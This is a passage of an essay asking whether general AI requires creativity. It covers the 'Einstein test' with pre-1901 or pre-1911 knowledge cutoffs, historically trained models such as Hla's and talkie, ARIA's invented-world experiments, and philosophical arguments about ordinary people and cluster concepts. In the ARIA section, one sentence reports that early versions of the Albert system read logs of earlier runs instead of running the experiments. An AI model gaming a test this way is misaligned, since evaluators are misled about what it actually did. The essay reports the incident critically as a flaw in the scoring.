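A system that is universal in principle may still be too slow to be useful. A home computer from 1980 is universal if somebody keeps adding memory, but it would take far too long to do what a modern phone does in a second. A universal explainer could likewise need a million years to reach relativity. Turing also proved that universal computers exist, and nobody has a comparable proof about explanation. The bigger problem for the case against an uncreative system is that universality would count in the system's favour.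 If the system can explain a flat battery, its failure to produce new physics would be a matter of speed, knowledge or interest, and Deutsch would have to call it general.

Deutsch also doubts that a programmer could specify creativity in advance. Suppose a programmer wants a program that produces new explanations of dark matter, and writes a list of acceptable answers to check its output against. None of those answers would be new, because the programmer would already have thought of them.

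Deutsch has since accepted one result that would persuade him. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future model that had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would unite gravity with quantum physics. The model could also explain how it had done so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch said he thought that would convince him. The explanation matters as well as the theory, because finding the right problem is part of what he means by creativity.

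### Zahavy on the jump to new axioms

*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), a paper on scientific judgement, describes a diagram of scientific discovery that Einstein drew in a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. Einstein put experience at the base. In his account, scientists make an intuitive jump from experience to basic principles, or axioms, because no logical path leads there. They then use logic to deduce consequences that they can check against experience.

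Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, identifies the jump with abduction, which means forming a new hypothesis. He contrasts it with induction, which infers a rule from many cases, and deduction, which applies a rule to a case. His example is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

Zahavy's first premise is that general relativity depended on new axioms. The most important was the equivalence principle, which holds that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. He then argues that Einstein couldn't have reached it by induction, because Newton's theory was so accurate that it left hardly any data for a new theory to explain. Its one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which scientists blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. An AI that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to learn from.

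Deduction couldn't have supplied the principle either, because the principle is an axiom and deductions start from axioms. That leaves abduction, which Zahavy thinks Einstein managed by imagining what a falling person would feel. Zahavy's last premise is that language models have no such experience to draw on. They manipulate the vocabulary of physics without access to the things it describes, so Zahavy considers them "structurally incapable" of this kind of abduction.

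Zahavy's conclusion is about scientific invention, not AGI. It would disqualify a system as AGI only if AGI required the ability to make jumps of this size, and Zahavy doesn't argue that it does.

He also concedes that an AI could plausibly notice that Maxwell's equations, which describe light, conflict with Newton's absolute time. He thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from the physical assumptions Einstein had by 1915. It might even catch the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them, wrongly believing that they didn't match Newton's law where gravity is weak.

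The most doubtful premise is that the jump depends on physical sensation. Einstein imagined a physicist in a sealed lift. If the lift stands on Earth, a dropped object with gravitational mass m_g and inertial mass m_i obeys

m_i a = m_g g, so a = (m_g / m_i) g.

Experiments before Einstein had shown that inertial and gravitational mass are equal to within about one part in a billion, so everything falls with acceleration g. Now suppose the lift is far out in space and a rocket pulls it upwards with acceleration g. The floor accelerates towards a dropped object, which again appears to fall with acceleration g, whatever it is made of. The physicist therefore can't tell which lift it is by dropping things. Anyone can work that out from published facts and a line of algebra.

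Einstein went further and proposed that no experiment inside the lift could tell the difference, including one with light. In the accelerating lift, the floor rises while a beam of light crosses, so the beam hits the far wall slightly lower down. If the two lifts are equivalent, gravity must bend light too. But in a lift three metres wide, the beam drops by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton, and nobody has ever felt an effect that small. Imagining a fall may have led Einstein to the question, but no remembered sensation could have told him that the equivalence applied to light.

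*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a related objection, that a body may be sufficient for abduction but not always necessary. For example, recognising that two separately developed theories have the same structure might not require one. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences and expects that abduction in mathematics would need a different kind of simulation. If so, lacking a body is not a general obstacle to creativity.

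Zahavy's account of existing tests raises another problem for the claim of a structural barrier. He accepts that the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver has to find a hidden rule from two to five examples, require an abductive leap, but says they lack physical simulation. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of these puzzles, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Models can evidently make some abductive leaps, so the claim has to be limited to leaps that require physical simulation.

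Other evidence points the same way but doesn't settle the matter. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the jump into four steps and tests the first two, which are dropping a standard answer that violates the stated constraints and finding the correct one. Several models could do both, but the testers had supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to come up with his own. *The Socratic PAUSE* calls Zahavy's limit debatable because laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by an AI system called Co-Scientist. The word "selected" matters because choosing which hypotheses to pursue is part of a scientist's job. In July 2026, *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann) still described language models' capacity for abduction as "poorly understood".

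### Hassabis on the full range of human thought

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Human minds have come up with new scientific theories and new games, so he concludes that AGI must be able to do that too. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he said that his benchmark had always been whether a system could invent its own scientific conjectures and not only prove existing ones. He noted that AI could play Go at the level of a world champion and asked, "But could a system invent Go?"

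In June 2026, Hassabis described true creativity as forming a new concept that doesn't just extrapolate from what people already know (Albergotti, 2026, *Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*). Like Zahavy, he thinks this may require an understanding of the physical world that text alone doesn't give. "Imagination is a type of simulation," he said. As a neuroscientist, he had linked imagination to memory in a 2007 paper on patients with hippocampal damage.

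The argument's weak point is its inference from what some people have done to what "the human mind" can do. Hardly anyone could have discovered relativity. Nobody knows who invented Go, or whether any one person did, and players may have refined its rules over many generations. If so, Go is an achievement of a culture, and it's odd to require it of a single system.

Inventing a playable new game is also too easy a test. In 2007, Cameron Browne's program Ludi produced the rules of Yavalath, a game that a publisher later sold. A player wins by getting four in a row but loses by getting three in a row first. Hassabis presumably means a game as deep and beautiful as Go, but people would have to play a new game for years to find out whether it was.

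Relativity is a better example. Einstein relied on other people too, including Grossmann, who helped him with the mathematics of curved space. But an AI taking the Einstein test could draw on the same literature, so it would only have to supply what Einstein added.

Hassabis expects AGI soon, even though he requires it to be creative. In October 2026, he expected it within two to three years, down from three to five in June, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He therefore seems to expect machines to meet the creativity requirement by about 2028 or 2029. He also hoped to work out the next level of physics with his AGI and some great human scientists.

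### Why the cutoff date matters

The Einstein test has at least two versions. In one, a system gets everything people knew in 1901 and must come up with special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. Another, which Kanchwala reports alongside Hassabis's October forecast, sets the cutoff at 1911 and requires general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that Hassabis proposed the 1911 version at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

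In 1901, physicists had two successful theories that conflicted. Newton's mechanics implied that an observer moving towards a light source should measure a higher speed of light, while Maxwell's equations gave a single speed. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and hadn't detected it. Einstein resolved the conflict by giving up the idea that time is the same for everyone. To pass the Einstein test, a system would have to do the same, starting from what physicists knew in 1901.

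虎嗅网's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026) predicts that current AI, given only the knowledge of 1901, would fail to invent relativity. It argues that the AI might notice the contradiction in the physics of the time but would keep looking for a solution inside the old framework, because it learned what is reasonable from old texts. This underestimates the old texts, since Ernst Mach had attacked absolute time in 1883 and Henri Poincaré had questioned in 1898 whether it means anything to say that two distant events happen at once. A system that had read both would not have to invent the doubt, though it would still have to take it seriously enough to build a theory on it. The article is more convincing when it says that a system may produce many hypotheses and be unable to tell which one deserves years of work.

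With a 1911 cutoff, the system gets much more help. In Zahavy's history, Einstein arrived at the equivalence principle in 1907 while writing a review of relativity. He published it in that review, so the system would start with the axiom that Zahavy considers the bottleneck. It would still have to realise that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and then find the right equations. Zahavy describes much of that last stage as a gruelling search of the kind that suits modern AI.

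A system could pass the 1911 test without making the jump that Zahavy says is impossible. A test of his claim should use a cutoff between 1905 and 1907, after special relativity and before the equivalence principle.

### A protocol for the test

Five researchers from computer science, psychiatry and related fields published a detailed protocol for the Einstein test in May 2026. It would work like this:

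1. The builders submit their system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historic discovery that the system has not seen. They collect what people knew before it, remove everything later, and make sure the system learns from nothing else.
3. The testers tell the system what problem scientists faced at the time, without pointing to the clues that turned out to matter.
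4. A team of experts acts as the system's research assistants. They supply the results of any experiment that was possible in the period, and they carry out new ones that the system designs.

The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or better. The run ends when the system submits a final answer or gives up.

Einstein himself might not have passed this test, because in 1913 he published a theory of gravity with the wrong equations and at first believed that only details remained. Under these rules, that would have ended his attempt two years before he found the right equations. A fairer protocol would let a system publish, receive objections and try again, but it would have to limit the number of attempts so that the system couldn't simply guess.

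The third step also gives the system part of the discovery. Newton's theory worked so well that few physicists in 1907 thought gravity needed a new one. Instructing a system to find one reveals that the problem is worth solving and has a solution. The protocol therefore tests whether a system can answer a great question, but not whether it could come up with the question itself, which Deutsch and Hassabis also want to know.

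Several practical questions remain open, including how much time and computing power the system gets and how many discoveries it must reproduce. The researchers also expect it to be very difficult to keep later knowledge out of the data.

### Hla's model of 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to come up with quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. His models have 3.29 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The standard version learned from 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, his page for one of its descendants. He then trained it further on physics texts and used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to make it reason about observations that 19th-century physics couldn't explain.

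Hla's prompts described phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets of energy. The model reportedly once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is quite close to Einstein's proposal. But most of its attempts failed, and it tended to imitate the phrasing of old physics books without showing an understanding of how the phenomena were related. That descendant scored 0.58 on Hla's own physics evaluation, and he considers a later one better.

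Even the good answer is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who knows about photons picked it out from many failures, and nothing suggests the model could have recognised it as the promising one. For general relativity, Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment with the lift. According to Zahavy, that thought experiment is the jump, so a correct answer would have shown only that the model could finish the argument.

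*GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* reports that some text from after 1900 also leaked into the standard base model's training data, so Hla built a separate, cleaner version. *GPT-1905* describes another model he made, with a later cutoff. It learned from about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers, including Max Planck's early work but nothing on special relativity.

### The 1930 model and its leaks

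*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and legal cases. It was the largest model of this kind that its makers knew of in April 2026. It can't take the relativity test because Einstein had finished both theories long before 1931. Levine and colleagues suggest testing it on later inventions and ideas instead, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

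Later knowledge still gets into talkie's training data, despite a filter that removes documents containing anachronistic phrases. When someone asked talkie who was president in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws from 1933 and 1935. It could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through a modern introduction to an old book or a wrong date in a library catalogue. A leak about Roosevelt doesn't matter much for physics, but a filter that misses the Second World War could easily miss a footnote about relativity.

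Training the model to hold a conversation created another way for modern ideas to enter it. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used the AI model Claude to judge talkie's answers and to chat with it. An earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after this process.

One result does show talkie generalising beyond its period. The researchers showed it some short programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked it to write new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the function that decodes the message, which required changing one plus sign to a minus sign. All its other correct programs were similarly simple, such as one that adds two numbers.

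### Worlds with hidden laws

Researchers can also test discovery without old texts, by inventing a world and seeing whether an AI can find its laws. Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan did this with planetary motion. They gave a model that specialised in orbits many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had discovered the law would have used it for every system. 张 reports that the model instead produced different laws for different systems, each wrong in its own way. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* quotes Vafa as saying that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

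Zahavy cites the study as evidence that models find shortcuts that fit the data but miss the underlying structure. The study is an awkward fit for his argument, because the model had plenty of data, and inferring a general rule from data is induction, which he says language models have mastered. We can also infer little from the experiment about a system that has read physics and can reason in words, because this model learned only from orbits.

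General-purpose models did better in an experiment by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five hidden rules that are nothing like those on Earth, and ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data.

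ARIA's system, Albert, runs a language model in several roles. An explorer makes the first observations with the three to six instruments available in each world. A theorist then proposes hypotheses and experiments, a director picks an experiment, and a technician carries it out. They repeat this until the director decides to submit a theory or 24 hours have passed.

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
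|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one rule | All rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

If each world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 rules. The last three worlds included rules that no model found. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

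The scoring is lenient. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept only the best result, so a model with a one-in-three chance of finding all the rules in a run would get full marks about 70% of the time. There is also no penalty for wrong rules, which rewards a system for submitting every guess it has. Early versions of Albert sometimes read the logs of previous runs instead of doing the experiments, until ARIA blocked access to the logs.

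Even with those reservations, the results count against the claim that language models can only repeat laws they have read. They are weaker evidence against Zahavy, because Albert's instruments determine what it can measure, it can collect unlimited data, and it starts from the premise that there are rules to find. Einstein had to decide that a question nobody was asking needed an answer, and then change what physicists meant by time. ARIA itself considers it an open question whether models can invent new categories or hypotheses that go "against the canon". *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), which cites Hassabis's 1911 test, also uses invented physics.

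### What a fail would show

Hla's model failed, but a failure is informative only if a system with the relevant ability would probably have passed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain type of model can make great discoveries. If a model of a capable type would pass 80% of the time and one of an incapable type never would, a failure lowers that 50% to 17%. But if the model is so small that it would pass only 1% of the time even if its type were capable, a failure lowers the 50% only to 49.7%.

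Hla's experiment is much closer to the second case. The model has 3.29 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and was trained on 22 billion tokens, fewer than seven per parameter. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of computing power. Talkie reaches 20, but its performance on programming tasks suggests that it isn't ready to investigate the geometry of space and time.

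Old text is also hard to use. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts.

More training text would help, up to a point. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of pre-1931 text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A cutoff of 1901 or 1911 would leave less text. Unless researchers find ways to train better models on the same text, the models given the Einstein test will be years behind those whose creativity people are debating.

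A control would make a failed test easier to interpret. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie, using the same design but text from the web. Hla could do the same, then ask the twin to explain relativity and use it to solve problems. If the twin couldn't do that after reading about the theory, nobody should expect its 1900 counterpart to invent it. If the twin could, and the 1900 model handled 19th-century physics well, its failure on the test would be real evidence of a missing ability.

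### What a pass would show

A clean pass would be strong evidence of creativity. The theory would be new to the system, even though other people already know it, and relativity is one of the clearest cases of transforming a conceptual space. Deutsch's worry about lists of acceptable answers wouldn't apply, because only the testers would have the list.

The main danger is that the answer has leaked into the training data. In the small model used earlier, a capable system would pass 1% of the time. If a stray footnote or a lucky guess would let an incapable system pass just as often, a pass leaves the probability that the system is capable unchanged at 50%. A sceptic would want to search the training data for anything close to the answer and to see the system's working. A system that had really made the discovery should also be able to explain why it rejected the alternatives.

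The testers would also have to count attempts. If a company ran a system 10,000 times and announced the one run that produced Einstein's equations, whoever recognised them would have done part of the creative work. Einstein knew in November 1915 that he was right because his new equations gave the correct orbit for Mercury. A system should likewise have to choose among its own theories and submit only one.

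Passing the Einstein test would remove Hassabis's stated doubt about scientific invention. If the system were a language model with a knowledge cutoff before 1907, passing would also refute Zahavy's claim about language models. But passing would not show that the system could write a good novel, and it wouldn't make up for a poor memory. Not everyone would accept that AGI requires passing such a demanding test.

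The protocol also has a forward-looking version, in which a system receives everything people know today and has to make a new breakthrough. Solving quantum gravity, the example Altman put to Deutsch, would qualify, and AI systems' recent solutions to open mathematical problems come closest so far. The material given to the system can't contain the answer, because nobody has it yet. But a fail would mean little, since the problem might be beyond everyone, and a pass in physics could take years to confirm. Einstein predicted the full bending of starlight by the Sun in 1915, but Arthur Eddington and his colleagues could not measure it until the solar eclipse of 1919.

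## The case against requiring creativity

Almost everyone would fail the Einstein test, and nobody concludes from this that almost everyone lacks general intelligence. The main argument against requiring creativity builds on that observation:

1. People are the standard case of general intelligence, so any definition of it has to include ordinary adults.
2. Most adults never have an important idea that is new to history.
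3. If general intelligence requires an ability, everything with general intelligence must have that ability.
4. General intelligence therefore can't require important ideas that are new to history, in people or in machines.

The argument needs only one counterexample, a person who is clearly intelligent but clearly incapable of creative ideas. It doesn't have to show that most adults are like this.

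### The *Nature* article

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) makes the best-known version of this argument. It argues that large language models already have general intelligence, and that critics deny this partly because they demand revolutionary discoveries from AI that they would never demand from individual people.

They sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California San Diego.

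| Tier | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

Chen and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the best language models had already reached the first two tiers.

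Creative ability isn't a requirement just because it first appears in the second tier. Hardly any adults could win an olympiad gold medal, so a definition that required the whole second tier would exclude nearly everyone. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues also remark that people credit each other with general intelligence on "much weaker evidence" than we already have for language models. People usually need only a decent conversation to judge that another person is generally intelligent.

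Chen and colleagues' definition is less clear about creativity. It requires "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", and its examples of breadth are mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks. A system that failed every creative task would lack one of those five areas. Chen and colleagues say that any exact threshold is arbitrary, so they leave open whether the other four would be sufficient. They clearly reject requiring genius, but a system with very little creativity is a borderline case for them.

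### Whether the premises hold

Chen and colleagues openly assume the first premise, that people have general intelligence, and think Turing would have done the same. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous, isn't convinced. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, but Easwaran sees no sign that he applied it to intelligence, a word that appears only once in the 1950 paper after the title. If people merely have a wide collection of skills, we can't infer from their lack of great ideas what a general mind would need. But most definitions of AGI compare the system with people, so anyone who uses one has already accepted the premise.

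The second premise describes what people do, but the conclusion is about what they can do. Many people who never had an important new idea may never have had the chance. Alex Bell and colleagues found in 2019 that American children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Differences in early maths scores explained less than a third of that gap.

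Still, the argument fails only if every ordinary adult could have such an idea in the right circumstances. Deutsch believes something close to this, since he thinks all people can in principle create any explanation. Anyone who disagrees can probably think of a sensible, capable acquaintance who would not have discovered relativity however much schooling they had.

### Everyday creativity

The argument is much weaker for a system that lacks everyday creativity, which nearly everyone has, but it still carries some weight. The system in the first section's invented profile was more creative than only 6% of adults, and nobody denies that those adults have general intelligence. The patients with hippocampal damage scored even lower on average for creativity with words, and few people would say that they were no longer generally intelligent, even though they had also lost much of their memory.

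The argument no longer applies when a system is less creative than any human. The fluent but unoriginal system can't think of one unusual use for a pencil, even when pressed. If no healthy adult is that limited, no such person can serve as a counterexample to disqualifying the system.

The fact that every generally intelligent being so far has had everyday creativity doesn't prove that general intelligence requires it, since every one of them has also had a liver. Chen and colleagues try to separate what intelligence requires from what people happen to have. They point out that an octopus can control its eight arms independently, which people can't do with their limbs. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, to show that intelligence doesn't depend on being able to move.

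Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, suggests a way to tell which properties are necessary for general intelligence when humans are the only example available. A property is necessary only if a system without it could not become competent in some substantial class of subjects, given enough time and information. Everyday creativity seems to pass this test, because a system without it couldn't learn storytelling, comedy or design even to an amateur standard. But professional creativity also passes, because a system without it could never do original research, and this would mean that most people lack general intelligence. The test therefore also needs a standard of competence. If the standard is what ordinary people can achieve, everyday creativity is necessary but professional creativity is not.

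*Animal and human innovation* reports that some researchers make innovation part of the definition of intelligence. It gives the example of Imo, a Japanese macaque who became known as a genius because she was the first macaque anyone had seen washing sweet potatoes. But simple processes such as learning by association can also produce innovations, and Imo couldn't have followed written instructions, so one new idea is poor evidence of a powerful general mind.

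Creativity can also include finding problems, and on this point the argument from ordinary people works against Chen and colleagues. They say a system can be intelligent without setting its own goals, like the Oracle of Delphi, who spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations. Ordinary adults do this constantly, such as when they notice that a hallway is too dark or that a friend has gone quiet and decide to do something about it. A system that never noticed a problem by itself would lack an ability that nearly all people have.

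### One person or all of humanity

Some people who worry about the dangers of AI object to defining AGI as a system that can do anything a human can do, because such a system would need the talents of both Einstein and Beethoven, and no human has had both. They argue that this definition lets people say AGI is far away because current systems can't do things that almost no human can do. They think "superintelligence" is a better word for a system that can do those things.

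Others reply that a definition of AGI is useless if most people meet it. Humanity became powerful through science and technology, which depend on abilities that most people lack. Those abilities made AGI seem so important and dangerous.

That reply is about importance, and an ability can be important without being part of general intelligence. It also gives exceptional individuals too much credit. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, innovations emerge from whole populations and require "a specific innovator no more than our thoughts require a specific neuron". Large leaps usually come from luck and from recombining existing ideas. Bakshi argues that even an individual's intelligence depends on institutions and knowledge inherited from earlier generations. A genius without teachers, books or anyone to build the instruments would not have achieved what humanity has,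 so it is unfair to compare one system with everyone who has ever lived.

A company can run a million copies of a system, however, and a million copies are more like a population than a person. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an idea that changes a field. In a test of one copy, this system would look exactly like one with no chance at all. But if the copies' chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

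1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

The probability stays at zero for the system with no chance. So a difference that nobody would notice between two people can matter a great deal between two populations.

It is generous to assume that copies of one model would come up with ideas independently. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists three influences on innovation: how much people interact, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much their ideas and practices differ. Copies of one model could interact constantly and pass on everything perfectly, but they might all have the same ideas. If asked for uses for a pencil, a million copies of the fluent but unoriginal system would list many ordinary ones.

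Shane Legg avoids choosing between the two comparisons by setting two thresholds, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. A "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. A "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after the first. Some uncreative systems would still miss the lower threshold, because Legg would also have teams of people search the system for weaknesses for months, with access to all its details, and it would qualify only if they found none. A system that couldn't develop a new theory might pass, though the fluent but unoriginal system probably wouldn't, because the teams would eventually ask it for something original, such as a joke.

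### Whether expert knowledge raises the standard

A reader commenting on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, complains that a lack of knowledge can explain why an ordinary adult makes no discoveries, but not why a language model that has read most of the scientific literature makes none. Chen and colleagues don't expect AI to match the best specialists in every field, because no person could. The reader answers that no person has an AI system's data, memory and energy supply either, and suggests comparing the system with a human who uses the same energy and space.

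Whether missing a discovery suggests a lack of imagination depends on what the person or system already knew. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described blood changes in people with Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder, and that a separate set described how fish oil affects the same properties of blood. Hardly anyone had connected the two. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support. Most adults had read neither set of papers, so their failure to see the connection isn't evidence that they lack imagination. A system that had read both and never saw it, even when asked for new treatments, would look unimaginative.

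This is a good argument about how to measure creativity, but it doesn't show that AGI requires more creativity. A professor who never has an original idea is no less generally intelligent than a bus driver who never has one, even though the professor had more opportunity.

The reader's objection is stronger if intelligence means doing a lot with limited resources. The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Chen and colleagues reject that approach, noting that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who needed a single year. But if efficiency matters, it matters for mathematics and languages as much as for creativity, so a system that learns inefficiently would have a weaker claim to being AGI even if it wrote wonderful novels.

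A reasonable middle position is to compare the system with an ordinary person who has had some training. Most people can't play chess, but most could play a passable game after a month of lessons. After a month of fiction lessons, they could probably write a passable short story with one or two ideas of their own. Nobody could expect a month of lessons to produce a theory like relativity, but a system trained on thousands of novels should be able to write a story at least that good.

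### The same requirement but different evidence

Chen and colleagues argue that we can't look inside other people's heads, so we infer their intelligence from conversation and problem solving, and that we should do the same for AI. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that a large enough table of prepared answers could in principle pass any typed test without being at all intelligent. He compares judging a machine to judging an apple. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been making imitations.

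Maudlin's point does not weaken the argument from ordinary people, because a requirement can be the same for everyone even if the evidence for meeting it has to differ. It does mean that a model needs to pass a harder test of creativity than a child to show the same ability, because the model may have read an idea that the child would have to think up.

The philosopher Edward Feser rejects the whole approach. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, has three complaints about the definition that Chen and colleagues use:

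- It is circular, because it explains intelligence by "cognitive" tasks, and a cognitive task is presumably one that requires intelligence.
- It is too broad, because a mere imitation of intelligence could meet it. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he hasn't found pyrite.
- It lists things that follow from intelligence, such as a capacity for mathematics, without saying what intelligence is. Water is clear, but being clear isn't what makes it water.

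Feser thinks intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He thinks computers, because of how they work, can only ever imitate this, as stage magicians can only imitate magic.

If Feser is right about computers, no AI system is intelligent and its creativity is irrelevant. His third complaint, however, supports the case against requiring creativity. If creative work follows from intelligence in the way mathematics does, then something can block it while the intelligence remains, as he says brain damage can block mathematics. But one of Feser's readers pointed out that brain damage can also stop a person from reasoning logically, which Feser counts as part of the essence of intelligence. The fact that something can block an ability therefore doesn't show whether the ability is essential to intelligence.

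In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that good results on a wide range of tests don't prove a system has it. This definition requires adaptability, which ordinary people have. But the paper also discounts some of AI's early solutions to open mathematical problems because they mostly recombined existing techniques. If most human innovation is also recombination, discounting those solutions holds machines to a higher standard than people.

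### Cluster concepts

The argument from ordinary people concerns whether creativity is necessary for general intelligence. Perhaps no single ability is necessary. General intelligence may be like games, which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein found have no one feature in common. Chess has a winner, but a child throwing a ball against a wall can't win or lose, and patience has only one player. Games resemble each other in overlapping ways, like members of a family.

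*AI and the Cluster Account of Art* (Helliwell, 2024) explains how Berys Gaut applied this idea to art in 2000. He listed ten properties that count towards something being art, such as beauty, complexity and the expression of emotion. Anything with all ten is art, and something with only some of them can be art too. No single property is necessary, but a work can't lack them all. Originality is one of the ten, so on Gaut's account even art doesn't require it. A medieval painter who faithfully copied a traditional icon could still have made a work of art.

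Gaut then adds that every artwork must result from somebody's action. Helliwell points out that this breaks Gaut's own rule against necessary conditions. Gaut's addition also shows that a concept can be mostly a cluster and still have one required feature. He derives the requirement from the word "work", since a work is something that somebody has done. It would be hard to derive a creativity requirement from the word "general" in the same way, because "general" suggests breadth and doesn't single out any ability.

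Longworth and Scarantino (2010) restate the cluster idea more simply in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*. There are several different sets of properties, each just enough to make something art, and an artwork must have at least one complete set. Suppose general intelligence worked this way, with any eight of ten abilities being enough. There would be 45 such sets, and a system without creativity could qualify through any of the nine that leave it out. But if every sufficient set included creativity, creativity would be necessary. Calling general intelligence a cluster therefore doesn't settle whether creativity is required, because that depends on which sets are sufficient.

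In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus says he thinks human-level intelligence is a cluster of some kind, a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense but not in another. He says people are tempted to treat intelligence as a single thing because of the history of intelligence testing. He also complains that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of superintelligence and of robots from films.

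Chen and colleagues' remark that there is no "bright line" is weaker support for treating general intelligence as a cluster of abilities, none of them required on its own. No exact height makes a person tall, but whether someone is tall still depends only on height. People with disabilities are better evidence. Someone who is blind, someone who can't form new memories and someone who can't do arithmetic each lack a different ability on the usual lists, and all three can still be generally intelligent. Reasoning may be an exception, since it is hard to imagine a generally intelligent person who can't reason at all.

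A definition of AGI that allows no gaps would also rule out many people. In the discussion below *AGI is Here*, a 2026 forum post, one commenter calls AGI "a cloud of things", and another replies that it "can't have exceptions" because people use the term in contrast to narrow AI, which can do some things as well as a human but not others. By that standard, a person who can't sing in tune would count as a narrow intelligence. The second commenter's stricter version, under which AGI must beat half of all human participants at every task, would exclude practically everybody.

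### Whether creativity should count for more

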